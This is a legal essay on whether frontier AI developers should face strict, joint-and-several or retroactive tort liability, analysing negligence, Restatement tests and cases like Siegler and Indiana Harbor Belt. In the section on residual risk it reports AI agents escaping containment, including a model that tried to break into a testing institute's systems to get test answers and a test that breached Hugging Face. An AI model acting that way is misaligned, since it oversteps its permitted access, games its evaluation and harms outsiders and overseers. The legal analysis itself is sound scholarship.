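# Strict and Retroactive Liability for Frontier AI Developers

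## Negligence, strict liability and retroactive liability

Tort law lets a person who has suffered harm sue whoever is responsible, usually for money. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. It applies to new technologies unless a statute exempts them, and *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no American statute shields software as such. A court can therefore hear a claim about artificial intelligence (AI) even if no legislature has passed a law on the subject.

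Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They are already liable for harm caused by their negligence, meaning their failure to take reasonable care. Some scholars and legislators want to extend this liability. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care. Retroactive liability would apply a new law to things the developer did before the law existed.

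The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Deterrence rests on the economic idea of a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. A firm that doesn't bear such a cost has little reason to reduce it, and a damages award makes the firm pay for it. Activities can also have externalised benefits, which are gains to society that the producer isn't paid for. AI development plausibly has plenty of both, which is one reason people disagree about how heavy the liability should be.

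### What a plaintiff must prove in negligence

If a contractor blasting rock for a new road sends a chunk of it through the roof of a nearby house, the homeowner must prove duty, breach, causation and damage to win in negligence. A water company must prove the same four elements against a developer if the developer's model helps a criminal write a computer worm that gets into the company's control systems and burns out the pumps. Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts* gives the standard of proof as the greater weight of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

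Duty is the legal obligation to take care not to harm the plaintiff, and defendants usually have one where physical injury and property damage are concerned. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The water company's claim is harder because a criminal's actions came between the developer and the harm. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant if the third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but AI companies will find that hard to argue because they have publicly warned about misuse. Still, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, so the result may well differ from state to state.

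Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. The contractor might have used too large a charge or left off the heavy mats that should have covered it. The developer might have released its model without checking what a criminal could do with it. Courts treat falling short of industry standards or safety statutes as strong evidence of carelessness, but complying with them does not guarantee that a defendant avoids liability.

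To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's breach, and that the connection is direct enough to count as a "proximate" cause, which mostly rules out remote and unforeseeable injuries. The homeowner can show this easily because the rock is on the living-room floor. The water company has to show that the attacker used this model and could not have carried out the attack without it. It also has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the water company must show that those tests would have found the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

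Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, has argued that because AI models are opaque, plaintiffs will often fail to prove that a developer's carelessness caused their injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that courts routinely loosen the proof of causation when an entire class of deserving plaintiffs would otherwise lose. If a manufacturer failed to print a warning, for instance, many courts let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reply answers Weil well on the link between carelessness and injury, but it helps less if the plaintiff cannot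 tell which model an attacker used.

Finally, damage means a kind of loss that the law recognises, such as the burnt-out pumps. If the worm had instead frozen the billing system for a week, the company would have lost only revenue, and courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss.

A plaintiff who proves all four elements recovers compensatory damages, which aim to restore what the plaintiff lost. If the roof costs $30,000 to replace, the plaintiff recovers that amount, plus something for pain and suffering if the rock hit anyone. Courts may add punitive damages, to punish or deter, but only for egregious conduct such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. A contractor who kept blasting after watching three earlier blasts throw rock at houses might have to pay them.

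### What strict liability removes, and where it applies

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove breach but must still prove causation and damage. The homeowner wins even if the contractor measured the charge correctly and laid every mat, provided that this blast threw the rock and the rock broke the roof. If the same rule covered the developer, the water company would not have to show what the developer should have done differently or connect its injury to a skipped test. It would still have to show that the model caused the injury, but that would be enough.

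Ramakrishnan suspects that plaintiffs would gain less in practice. Judges tend to require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and they might require more if carelessness were no longer at issue. He admits that this is speculative. Plaintiffs would also still want evidence of carelessness, because punitive damages depend on it under either rule.

American law mainly applies negligence, with strict liability limited to certain areas. The contractor is strictly liable because courts class blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity, roughly an uncommon one that creates serious risk to others even when the people doing it are careful. The liability falls on whoever carries on the activity, and courts have generally refused to extend it to businesses that merely sold the dangerous thing. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that courts should also class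 creating powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this conceivable but note that courts are reluctant to add new activities to the category.

Strict products liability depends on a defect in the product. Suppose the contractor did everything right but a faulty detonator went off early. The homeowner can sue the detonator's manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to prove that the detonator was defective when sold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), the spread of this doctrine from the 1960s made it substantially easier for injured people to recover damages, and many states began to limit it in the 1980s. The doctrine is less strict than its name suggests, because under one common test the jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether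 the designer was reasonable.

The water company would have difficulty bringing a products liability claim because courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A model that competently writes the code a user asks for is also not obviously defective, so the company would have to argue that the model lacked safeguards a better design would have included.

Employers' liability, or vicarious liability, makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If one of the contractor's crew carelessly doubles the charge, the contractor pays, even if it trained him well. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reports that defenders of the rule say it makes employers more careful about whom they hire and how they supervise. The liability is strict only for the employer, because the employee must still have committed a tort. A developer is therefore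 already liable for an engineer who carelessly leaves a safeguard switched off. Some scholars would go further and make developers answer for the "torts" of their models as they do for those of their employees. But a model is not a legal person, so a court would first have to decide what counts as wrongful behavior by a model.

### From developer to deployer to user

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer sets through training. Other businesses, called deployers, build the model into their own products, such as a coding assistant or a bank's customer-service agent. Users then give it instructions. The developer, deployer and user can each contribute to an injury, and how much control the developer keeps depends on how it releases the model.

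In a closed release, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Deployers and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Deployers can often fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), but only through the developer's systems. The developer can log requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut off access.

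An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, change and run. Outside researchers can study it in ways that an API does not allow, and smaller companies can build on it without depending on a large one. But a user with modest technical skill can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot take the model back. Staged release is an option between closed and open-weight release, in which the developer first gives a powerful model to selected parties, such as the operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can fix their weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Harm can also arise with no deployer or user involved, when someone steals the weights or when a model escapes while the developer is using it internally. Negligence covers both events, but products liability does not, because it depends on a sale or distribution.

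The form of release affects how easily the water company can sue. The developer's logs may show an attack made through an API, but there may be no record if the attacker ran an open-weight copy on his own computer. This gives developers a perverse incentive to choose open-weight release, the riskier form. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence counters this incentive because choosing the riskier release without good reason is itself evidence of breach, whereas strict liability has no equivalent. His argument seems to depend on courts being lenient about causation, since a developer that nobody can connect to the attack pays nothing under either rule, however careless the release.

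Liability is also harder to assign when someone other than the developer deploys the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights under a commercial agreement, carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient as a result. Under negligence, the university may have to pay, but the developer would not unless it had reason to distrust the university. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer liable too. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept such a rule, and supporters of strict liability usually propose a narrower one.

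### When several companies share the blame

Joint and several liability determines who bears the loss when a responsible party cannot pay. Suppose the attacker reached the model through a deployer's coding assistant and launched the worm from servers that a careless hosting company rented to him. The worm causes $90 million in damage that nobody can sensibly divide into separate injuries. The court holds the developer, the deployer and the hosting company equally responsible, but the hosting company is bankrupt.

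If each company owes only its own share, the water company collects $30 million from the developer and $30 million from the deployer, and bears the bankrupt host's $30 million share itself. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $90 million from the developer. The developer may then bring a claim for contribution, but it will recover only the deployer's $30 million. Its net cost is therefore $60 million, or $45 million if the governing rule makes the two solvent companies split the host's share.

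None of this requires strict liability, since all three companies could be sued for ordinary negligence. The risk of a defendant's bankruptcy moves from the victim to the other defendants, and falls mostly on the one with the most money. In AI cases that will often be the developer.

### What makes liability retroactive

The best-known American example of retroactive liability is the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes those connected with a contaminated site pay for its clean-up. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Superfund Liability* describes this liability as strict, joint and several, and retroactive. A legislature could adopt any one of these features without the others.

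Retroactive liability applies a new legal rule to conduct that took place before the rule was made. For example, a state might require only reasonable care from blasting contractors in 2026. A contractor who blasted carefully that year but damaged a house would not be liable. If the legislature made blasters strictly liable in 2030 and applied the new rule to earlier blasts, the homeowner could then sue over the 2026 damage.

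Retroactive liability is often confused in debate with two other things. The first is long-tail harm, which appears years after the conduct that caused it. If the 2026 blast opens a hairline crack and the wall gives way in 2041, a court that applies the law of 2026 is not imposing retroactive liability. The second is the fact that tort judgments come after accidents. A jury in 2028 may decide that the charge used in 2026 was too large, but the contractor already had a duty to take care when he set it. Lawyers call this liability *ex post* (after the event), in contrast to *ex ante* regulation (before it), but the term does not imply that the rules have changed.

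Open-weight release is a harder case because the developer cannot undo it. Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights in 2026, a strict-liability statute passes in 2029 and the worm strikes in 2031. Applying the statute to that release would be retroactive because the release came before the law, even though the harm came later. If the model were closed and the developer kept offering access after 2029, knowing the new rule, liability for that later conduct would not be retroactive.

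### What each rule would add to negligence

Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and Weil, who wants much more liability, agrees. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly already be liable if a worm written during testing escaped because of poor containment, if a model told to make money hacked into bank accounts, or if a criminal exploited a model released without reasonable safeguards. There is little case law on any of this. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose restatements of the law many courts follow, approved a new project on principles of civil liability for AI.

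Developers already face negligence liability, so the question is what each further rule would add. Strict liability would also cover cases in which the developer took reasonable care, and cases in which it did not but the plaintiff cannot prove it. Weil claims that it would add more than this. He points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but never whether the trip was worth the danger or the car needed to be so big. He expects courts to ask similarly whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

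Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason why releasing a dangerous model should be different. If he is right, strict liability would add less than its supporters think, although a plaintiff suing for negligence would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable.

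Joint and several liability would make a developer pay any shares of damages that other liable companies leave unpaid, wherever state law does not already require this. Retroactive liability would also cover releases that developers have already made. Developers can no longer take more care over those releases, so the case for covering them has to rest mainly on compensating victims or on how it would change what developers expect of future legislatures.

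## How courts identify abnormally dangerous activities

Judges mostly decide case by case whether an activity other than blasting is abnormally dangerous. They consult the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts, which have offered three tests since 1938. All three go back to an English case about a flooded coal mine.

### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

In the 1860s John Rylands, a mill owner, had a reservoir built on his land. The water broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded his neighbour Thomas Fletcher's working mine. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) explains why Fletcher had no obvious claim. Rylands did not know about the old workings, so he had not been negligent, although his contractors probably had. The flooding was too indirect to count as trespass, and it was not a nuisance because nuisance required something offensive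 to the senses or recurring damage.

Justice Blackburn nevertheless ruled for Fletcher in 1866, holding that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He compared the reservoir to straying cattle and to fumes from an alkali works, and believed he was only describing settled law. The House of Lords upheld the result in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), but Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Later English judges took "non-natural" to mean out of the ordinary for the place.

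American courts were slow to agree on the *Rylands* rule. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s, but an Illinois court in 1877 made a city pay for blasting damage even though its contractor had used "all due care, skill and caution", as a federal trial court recounted in *Ind. Harbor Belt R. Co. v. Am. Cyanamid Co* (1981). By the 1930s close to half the states had accepted the rule in some form.

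The first Restatement (1938) called these activities "ultrahazardous". They had to carry a risk of serious harm to other people or their property that even "the utmost care" could not eliminate, and they could not be "a matter of common usage". Francis Bohlen, who drafted it, admitted in an early note that few cases outside blasting supported his rule. He also left out English law's concern with where an activity takes place, so storing dynamite in a desert was as ultrahazardous as storing it in a city.

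William Prosser, who drafted the second Restatement, wanted to put the place back. He also thought that almost anything short of atomic energy was perfectly safe if people took the utmost care, so he changed the standard to reasonable care and renamed the category "abnormally dangerous". His first draft made an unsuitable location a requirement. His advisers objected that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere, and Prosser could not write a definition that covered both atomic energy and "a water tank in the wrong place". He settled for a list. Section 520 of the second Restatement, published in 1977, asks judges to consider:

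- (a) whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
- (b) how likely it is that any harm will be great;
- (c) whether the risk would remain despite reasonable care;
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- (e) whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

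The factors are easiest to see in *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a New York case that Judge Richard Posner later used to explain them. A balloonist came down by accident in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that ran to rescue him trampled the vegetables. The balloonist had to pay for the damage, although he had not been careless. Such accidents were likely, and this one could have been serious if he had landed on the crowd. Even with great care, he could not have chosen where to land. Ballooning was rare, a city was a bad place for it, and the public gained little from it.

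In that case, all six factors supported the same result. When the factors conflict, section 520 gives judges little help because it assigns them no weights. According to the official commentary, one factor may not be enough, but a plaintiff does not need all six. Prosser himself told the Institute that he disliked the section because it was so indefinite.

The third Restatement (2010) returned to two requirements. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage. Place and value to the community are no longer separate factors. Judges have less discretion than under section 520, although they must still decide what counts as "highly significant". A common activity can never qualify under section 20, whereas under section 520 a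 judge could impose strict liability on one if the other factors were strong enough. In practice the two tests may not differ much. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, treats the change as one of wording, and quotes a Restatement reporter who observed that very few activities had qualified under the second test and expected the third to make no difference.

### Gasoline on a highway, acrylonitrile in a rail yard

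In November 1967, a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of gasoline came loose from its truck on a freeway ramp in Olympia, Washington, crashed through a fence and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, a seventeen-year-old on her way home from work, drove into the spilled gasoline, which caught fire and killed her.

Her estate sued the driver and the trucking company, and lost. The jury heard that the driver had inspected the trailer before leaving, that 95 percent of such rigs used the same type of coupling, and that the springs had broken under a stress that no inspection could have predicted. The Washington Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972). It held that the jury should at least have been told it could infer negligence from the accident itself. The court went further and held the defendants strictly liable, leaving only the damages for trial.

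The justices gave two main reasons. First, hauling thousands of gallons of gasoline at speed along a public road is extremely dangerous, and even a careful haulier cannot guard against hidden flaws in the metal, defects in the road or other people's negligence. It made no difference that gasoline could not practicably be transported any other way. Second, a gasoline fire tends to destroy the evidence of what caused it, so a victim who had to prove negligence might lose because of the danger the haulier had created. The same court had recently refused to impose strict liability for a burst water main, which it considered common, suitably placed and unlikely to break.

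Justice Rosellini agreed, adding that a haulier can spread the loss among its customers. But he would not have made the haulier pay if another driver had negligently hit the truck. Section 522 of the second Restatement is stricter. It keeps the person carrying on the activity liable even if a third person's unexpected negligence or recklessness caused the harm, though it does not mention deliberate wrongdoing.

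The other leading case began in January 1979, when a railroad tank car leaked in a switching yard just south of Chicago. American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, had loaded the car in Louisiana with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid used to make plastics and acrylic fibres. District Judge Moran put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and the number of people evacuated at about 3,000. The state ordered the switching railroad, Indiana Harbor Belt, to decontaminate the site. The work cost $981,022.75, and the railroad sued Cyanamid to get the money back.

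The trial court held Cyanamid strictly liable. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), the court gave weight to the homes next to the yard and reasoned that acrylonitrile was dangerous enough to create a great risk of serious harm even if a spill was unlikely. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed the ruling in 1990. Both courts applied section 520 to the same spill, which shows how much discretion its six factors leave to judges.

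Posner wrote the appeals court's opinion, which Open Casebook reprints in full. He began with factor (c). He argued that negligence is the ordinary rule and that courts need not replace it where careful people can avoid the accident. Strict liability is useful where care cannot prevent accidents but a firm could move, change or reduce the activity. Acrylonitrile does not corrode the valves of a well-maintained tank car, so somebody had been careless, whether Cyanamid, the company that leased it the car, the railroad that hauled the car north or Indiana Harbor Belt itself. The threat of a negligence suit was enough to deter such carelessness.

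Posner also doubted that strict liability would lead anyone to a safer route. Railroads run through hubs in cities. A detour around Chicago might be longer or use worse track, which would make an accident more likely even if it made one less harmful. Acrylonitrile was only the fifty-third most hazardous of the 125 hazardous materials that railroads carried in the greatest volume. If its shippers were strictly liable, the shippers of at least the 52 more hazardous materials would be too. The chemical industry had warned that this would be devastating, but Posner thought that inconsistent with the industry's own case, because if care prevents nearly all spills, strict liability would add little to what firms already pay.

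Posner's best-known point is that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities". Natural gas is flammable and poisonous, yet running a gas well is not abnormally dangerous. The activity here was moving acrylonitrile by rail, and Cyanamid was sued as the manufacturer that shipped it, whereas the trucking company in *Siegler* was carrying out the dangerous activity itself. Posner also thought that highway transport might remain riskier than rail even with careful driving, and noted that no fire had destroyed the evidence in the rail yard.

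Posner's reasoning about care is persuasive if the victim can find out who was careless. But several companies may handle a tank car, and a plaintiff who knows that one of four was negligent may still be unable to prove which. Posner did not regard this as a serious obstacle on the record before him. He also decided the question as a matter of law, without a trial, and based his view that a careful shipper's risk was "negligible" on the record and published sources. He left open whether shippers of more dangerous cargo, such as bombs, might be strictly liable, and sent the railroad's negligence claim back to the trial court.

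Posner's opinion is now standard reading in American torts courses, according to Sykes (2007). *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a Nebraska federal court that followed it in 2005, holding that the doctrine covered activities and not a product such as hydrogen sulfide. But Posner was a federal judge predicting how the Illinois courts would rule, and state courts are free to disagree. Levmore, in *Richard Posner, the Decline of the Common Law, and the Negligence Principle*, points out that Posner never had the chance to shape the law as a state judge.

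Most courts seem to share his preference for negligence. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions from the previous 35 years, concentrating on those after 1980, and found that plaintiffs rarely won. Although section 520 lists (c) as one of six factors, judges treated it as close to decisive, usually without hearing evidence on it. They tended to ask whether care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which is easier than eliminating the risk. They also defined activities broadly. For example, they usually described the activity as storing petroleum underground, which care can make safe, rather than as keeping a leaking tank underground, which no amount of care can make safe. Boston objects that modern courts in effect require negligence to be impossible to prove, whereas in the older cases the plaintiff merely had not proved it.

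These opinions are good evidence of the reasons judges will accept for strict liability, such as a danger that remains despite careful work or an accident that destroys the proof, but they are poor evidence of how liability affects behaviour. *Siegler* includes no data on whether liability led gasoline hauliers to buy stronger springs or drive fewer miles. Posner's claim that strict liability encourages firms to relocate or cut back came from economic theory, not data on shippers who had faced it. Reported decisions also leave out the claims companies settled privately.

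### Common activities

An activity can be very dangerous and still not be subject to strict liability if enough people do it. Driving is the usual example. The third Restatement counts an activity as common if a large fraction of the community takes part, or if its presence is pervasive even though only one company does it, as with a utility whose gas pipes run under every street. Shavell (2018) notes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts have classified operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances, spraying pesticides and putting on fireworks displays as common. Other courts have classified some of these activities, including pesticide spraying, as uncommon.

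Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wants courts to drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. Under it, a court can hold one person in a town strictly liable for a dangerous activity, but not if a hundred people do the same thing, even though each of them is just as dangerous. The requirement therefore excludes the activities that cause the most accidents. He finds no other country that restricts strict liability this way, and argues that the first Restatement's advisers devised the requirement themselves. Boston traces the requirement to Bohlen's attempt to restate the English idea of non-natural use.

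Posner defends the requirement by arguing that people are unlikely to tolerate a very common activity unless its hazards are modest or they have learned to control them. That may often be true, but it is a reason to look closely at how dangerous a common activity is, which factors (a) to (c) already require. Shavell has the stronger policy argument, but he is arguing for a change in the law, and a defendant today can rely on the requirement.

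### Harm of the wrong kind

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. The standard illustration is the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954). In May 1951 a logging company was blasting a road about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. Mink were giving birth at the time, and the noise and vibration frightened the mothers into killing their young. After the ranch manager complained, the company used smaller charges but kept blasting. Foster won $1,953.68 at trial for the kittens he lost after the complaint, but the Supreme Court reversed because the risk of frightening mink into killing their young is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous.

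The justices overturned the award. They reasoned that blasting is ultrahazardous because it throws debris and shakes the ground and air hard enough to hurt people or damage property directly. The risk that a distant blast will upset unusually nervous animals is not part of that danger. They attributed the loss to the temperament of mink and Foster's unusual use of his land, but left open the possibility that he might have won on another theory. Section 519 of the second Restatement sets the same limit. A plaintiff must therefore show that the injury resulted from the danger that justified strict liability.

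### Makers and sellers

In July 1982 an inmate escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a handgun small enough to wear as an ornament on a belt buckle. Burkett sued two gun manufacturers. After a federal court dismissed his claims for negligence and products liability, he argued that designing and selling such a gun to the public was itself abnormally dangerous, and alleged that all six factors were present.

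In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), a federal court asked the Oregon Supreme Court whether state law allowed strict liability for making and selling a small handgun. The Oregon court answered that it did not. It had already imposed strict liability for burning fields and spraying herbicide from the air, and it accepted that firing a small handgun might qualify too. But making and selling one seemed dangerous only because of what a buyer might do with it. Holding the manufacturer liable for that reason would make businesses pay for whatever harm their products led to. Oregon had already rejected that theory, called enterprise liability, as a sufficient ground for strict liability.

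Other courts had reached the same result in gun cases. A Louisiana federal court had allowed a similar claim in 1983, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision two years later. On appeal, Judge John Minor Wisdom noted that selling a handgun injures nobody directly, since any injury comes from what a third party does with it. The same limit applies to other products. In *Indiana Harbor Belt*, Posner wrote that a manufacturer is not carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in other hands, even if the manufacturer could foresee the danger. He cited *City of Bloomington Indiana v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1989), in which a city had sued the chemical supplier Monsanto.

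The Oregon justices and Posner gave slightly different reasons. The Oregon justices reasoned that the maker of a non-defective product is not strictly liable because the danger lies in someone else's conduct. Posner focused more on who could prevent the accident. He thought a chemical company was badly placed to choose railroad routes, but he conceded that if Cyanamid could feasibly have made a less hazardous chemical for the same uses, there would be an argument for holding manufacturers strictly liable for accidents in transit. He did not assess the strength of that argument because nobody had suggested that such a chemical existed.

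## Whether frontier AI development meets the legal test

Judges classify activities as abnormally dangerous, so a plaintiff suing a frontier developer must first identify the activity. Three could injure strangers: training models and using them internally, mainly to speed up the developer's own research and test other models; offering a model as a service on computers the developer controls; and publishing a model's weights. Weil, who compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, thinks strict liability suits both training and deployment. But applying the Restatements' factors leads to different results for the three activities.

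No court appears to have decided whether frontier AI development meets the test. Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, thinks a plaintiff will eventually ask one to. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), he argues that the plaintiff should win.

### The danger that remains after reasonable care

Both of the current Restatement tests depend heavily on whether a serious risk remains despite reasonable care. Weil thinks advanced AI meets this requirement. He argues that reasonable care may not bring the risk of catastrophe below the "highly significant" level, whether the cause is human misuse or a model acting against its developer's intentions. He expects the claim to be controversial. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot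 predict or prevent". After such a failure, a plaintiff could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also starts from what developers do not know. She compares AI with nuclear power, whose creators likewise admitted that they did not fully understand how much harm it could do. Her worked example is software that hospitals use to choose which patients get extra care. A 2019 study found that one such program predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Because less money had historically been spent on Black patients' care, the program passed over some who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Henson argues that using the program is an activity, like pumping propane from a truck into a storage tank, and that doctors cannot make it safe because they never see the data behind the program.

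This example is weaker than Henson's general argument. The doctors could not have found the error, but outside researchers did, and a careful designer might have found it before selling the program. Henson also describes the dangerous activity as the doctors' use of the program, so her reasoning seems to make the hospital liable rather than the company that built it.

The evidence about training and internal use is better. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Porcaro writes that in the British case, a model given an impossible test tried to break into the AI Security Institute's own systems to find the answers. Porcaro argues that models are getting better at exploiting security flaws, that specific training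 adds to this skill, and that safeguards will always be imperfect because the models are complex and accept any input a user types.

His main example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. But he also says that OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, which would support an ordinary negligence claim. Posner rejected strict liability for the acrylonitrile spill because somebody had been careless, and a judge could do the same here. Failures at four organisations, including a government institute that specialises in testing models, are better evidence that a serious risk remains even with ordinary care. They may also mean that a young industry has not yet learned how to build a secure test environment.

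The case for strict liability is weaker for a model that the developer offers as a service, because the developer can still watch for misuse, cut off users and correct flaws as they appear. These measures will not prevent every injury. But Boston found that judges usually ask whether care can reduce a risk to an acceptable level, and many would probably decide that it can here.

A developer that publishes weights gives up all these measures. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers have not yet found safeguards that reliably survive tampering. He adds that people may discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release, so a developer can publish a dangerous capability without knowing it. If a judge describes the activity as publishing weights, the plaintiff has a good argument for strict liability, because very little care is possible afterwards. If the judge describes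 it as releasing a model, the case looks like negligence, because the developer could have avoided the danger by keeping the weights to itself. Boston's survey suggests that judges tend to prefer the broader description.

Ramakrishnan's view that a release can itself be negligent also responds to Weil's point about unpredictable behaviour. He found no case in which an AI developer had answered an injury claim by saying the model's behaviour was impossible to foresee or stop. Developers have instead said they took reasonable precautions. He thinks the first defence would invite punitive damages, and it would also help a plaintiff argue that care could not remove the risk.

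The reply works for releases that were not worth the risk, but it does not cover one that was worth the risk and injured somebody anyway. The second Restatement's commentary, which Henson quotes, draws a similar distinction, noting that merely carrying on an activity may be negligent if its value does not justify its risk. Strict liability matters most for activities that are reasonable to carry on but still dangerous. Weil therefore needs a judge to accept that some frontier releases are both reasonable and dangerous.

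### Common use, place and value

Weil considers it clear that training and deploying frontier models are not common activities, at least with current technology, because they require so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects this to change. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model, and who expected Chinese open-weight models to do so within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that the activity will become harder to call uncommon as more developers reach that level.

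His argument is not very convincing for training. Courts treat blasting as uncommon even though many contractors do it, and even a few dozen frontier developers would be a tiny fraction of any community. The argument is more convincing for a public AI service. A chatbot that people use every day at home and at work is more like the gas pipes under every street, which the third Restatement counts as common, than like blasting.

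A court could classify open-weight release as common or uncommon, depending on which activity it considers. Few companies publish the weights of very capable models, so a judge who looked at publishing would probably call it uncommon. But anyone with suitable hardware can run the published models, so a judge who looked at running them might not. The choice would matter most under the Third Restatement, where a common activity can never qualify as abnormally dangerous.

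Location matters little for most software, and Henson would remove both location and common use from the test for AI. But location might matter when a developer uses a model internally. If the developer tested the model's hacking skills on a machine that could reach the internet, a plaintiff could compare this to storing dynamite in a city.

Under the second Restatement, judges also weigh an activity's dangers against its value to the community. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A judge would most easily see the value of a public AI service that doctors and programmers rely on. Open weights have value too, particularly for outside researchers. The value of a risky internal test is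 harder for an outsider to see, although developers run many such tests for safety reasons.

### Whether the developer carries on the activity

Ramakrishnan's strongest doctrinal objection is that courts generally do not hold people liable merely for selling or distributing dangerous things. Besides the Oregon handgun case, he cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's highest court held that someone who possesses a lawful but dangerous object is not automatically liable when another person takes it and uses it to commit a crime.

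This objection does not apply to training and internal use, because the developer has not sold anything and is running the model itself. If the model breaks out of a test and damages a stranger's equipment, the developer is in much the same position as the contractor whose blast threw the rock. *Bridges* suggests, however, that a developer would not be strictly liable merely because a criminal stole its weights and misused them, although it might have been negligent in guarding them.

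The objection has some force for a public service. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the rule as protecting manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control and possession. A model that runs on the developer's computers never leaves the developer's control and possession, so a plaintiff can make an argument that was unavailable against the handgun manufacturers. The argument is strongest if a user gives the model a harmless goal and the model pursues it by harmful means. If the user tells the model to attack somebody, the developer can argue that the danger came from the user's conduct, as it did in the gun cases.

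The objection is most serious for open-weight release, because the developer cannot recall the weights and other people decide how to use them. A plaintiff could argue that publishing the weights is itself the dangerous activity, but handgun manufacturers won even though the danger from their buyers was similarly foreseeable. Courts may therefore be least likely to impose strict liability for open-weight release, even though its risks may be the hardest to control.

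Porcaro would avoid part of this difficulty by making a model's hosting provider and its user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using the model. This rule would cover a developer that hosts its own model as a service, but not one that only publishes weights, unless the injury occurs during that developer's own testing.

### Physical injury and stolen data

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of injury to people and property, not of financial loss or data theft. He thinks judges might stretch the doctrine, especially if a cyberattack has physical effects. The breaches he describes would be poor test cases because the data known to have been compromised were answers to a benchmark. The water company with burnt-out pumps would have a much stronger claim.

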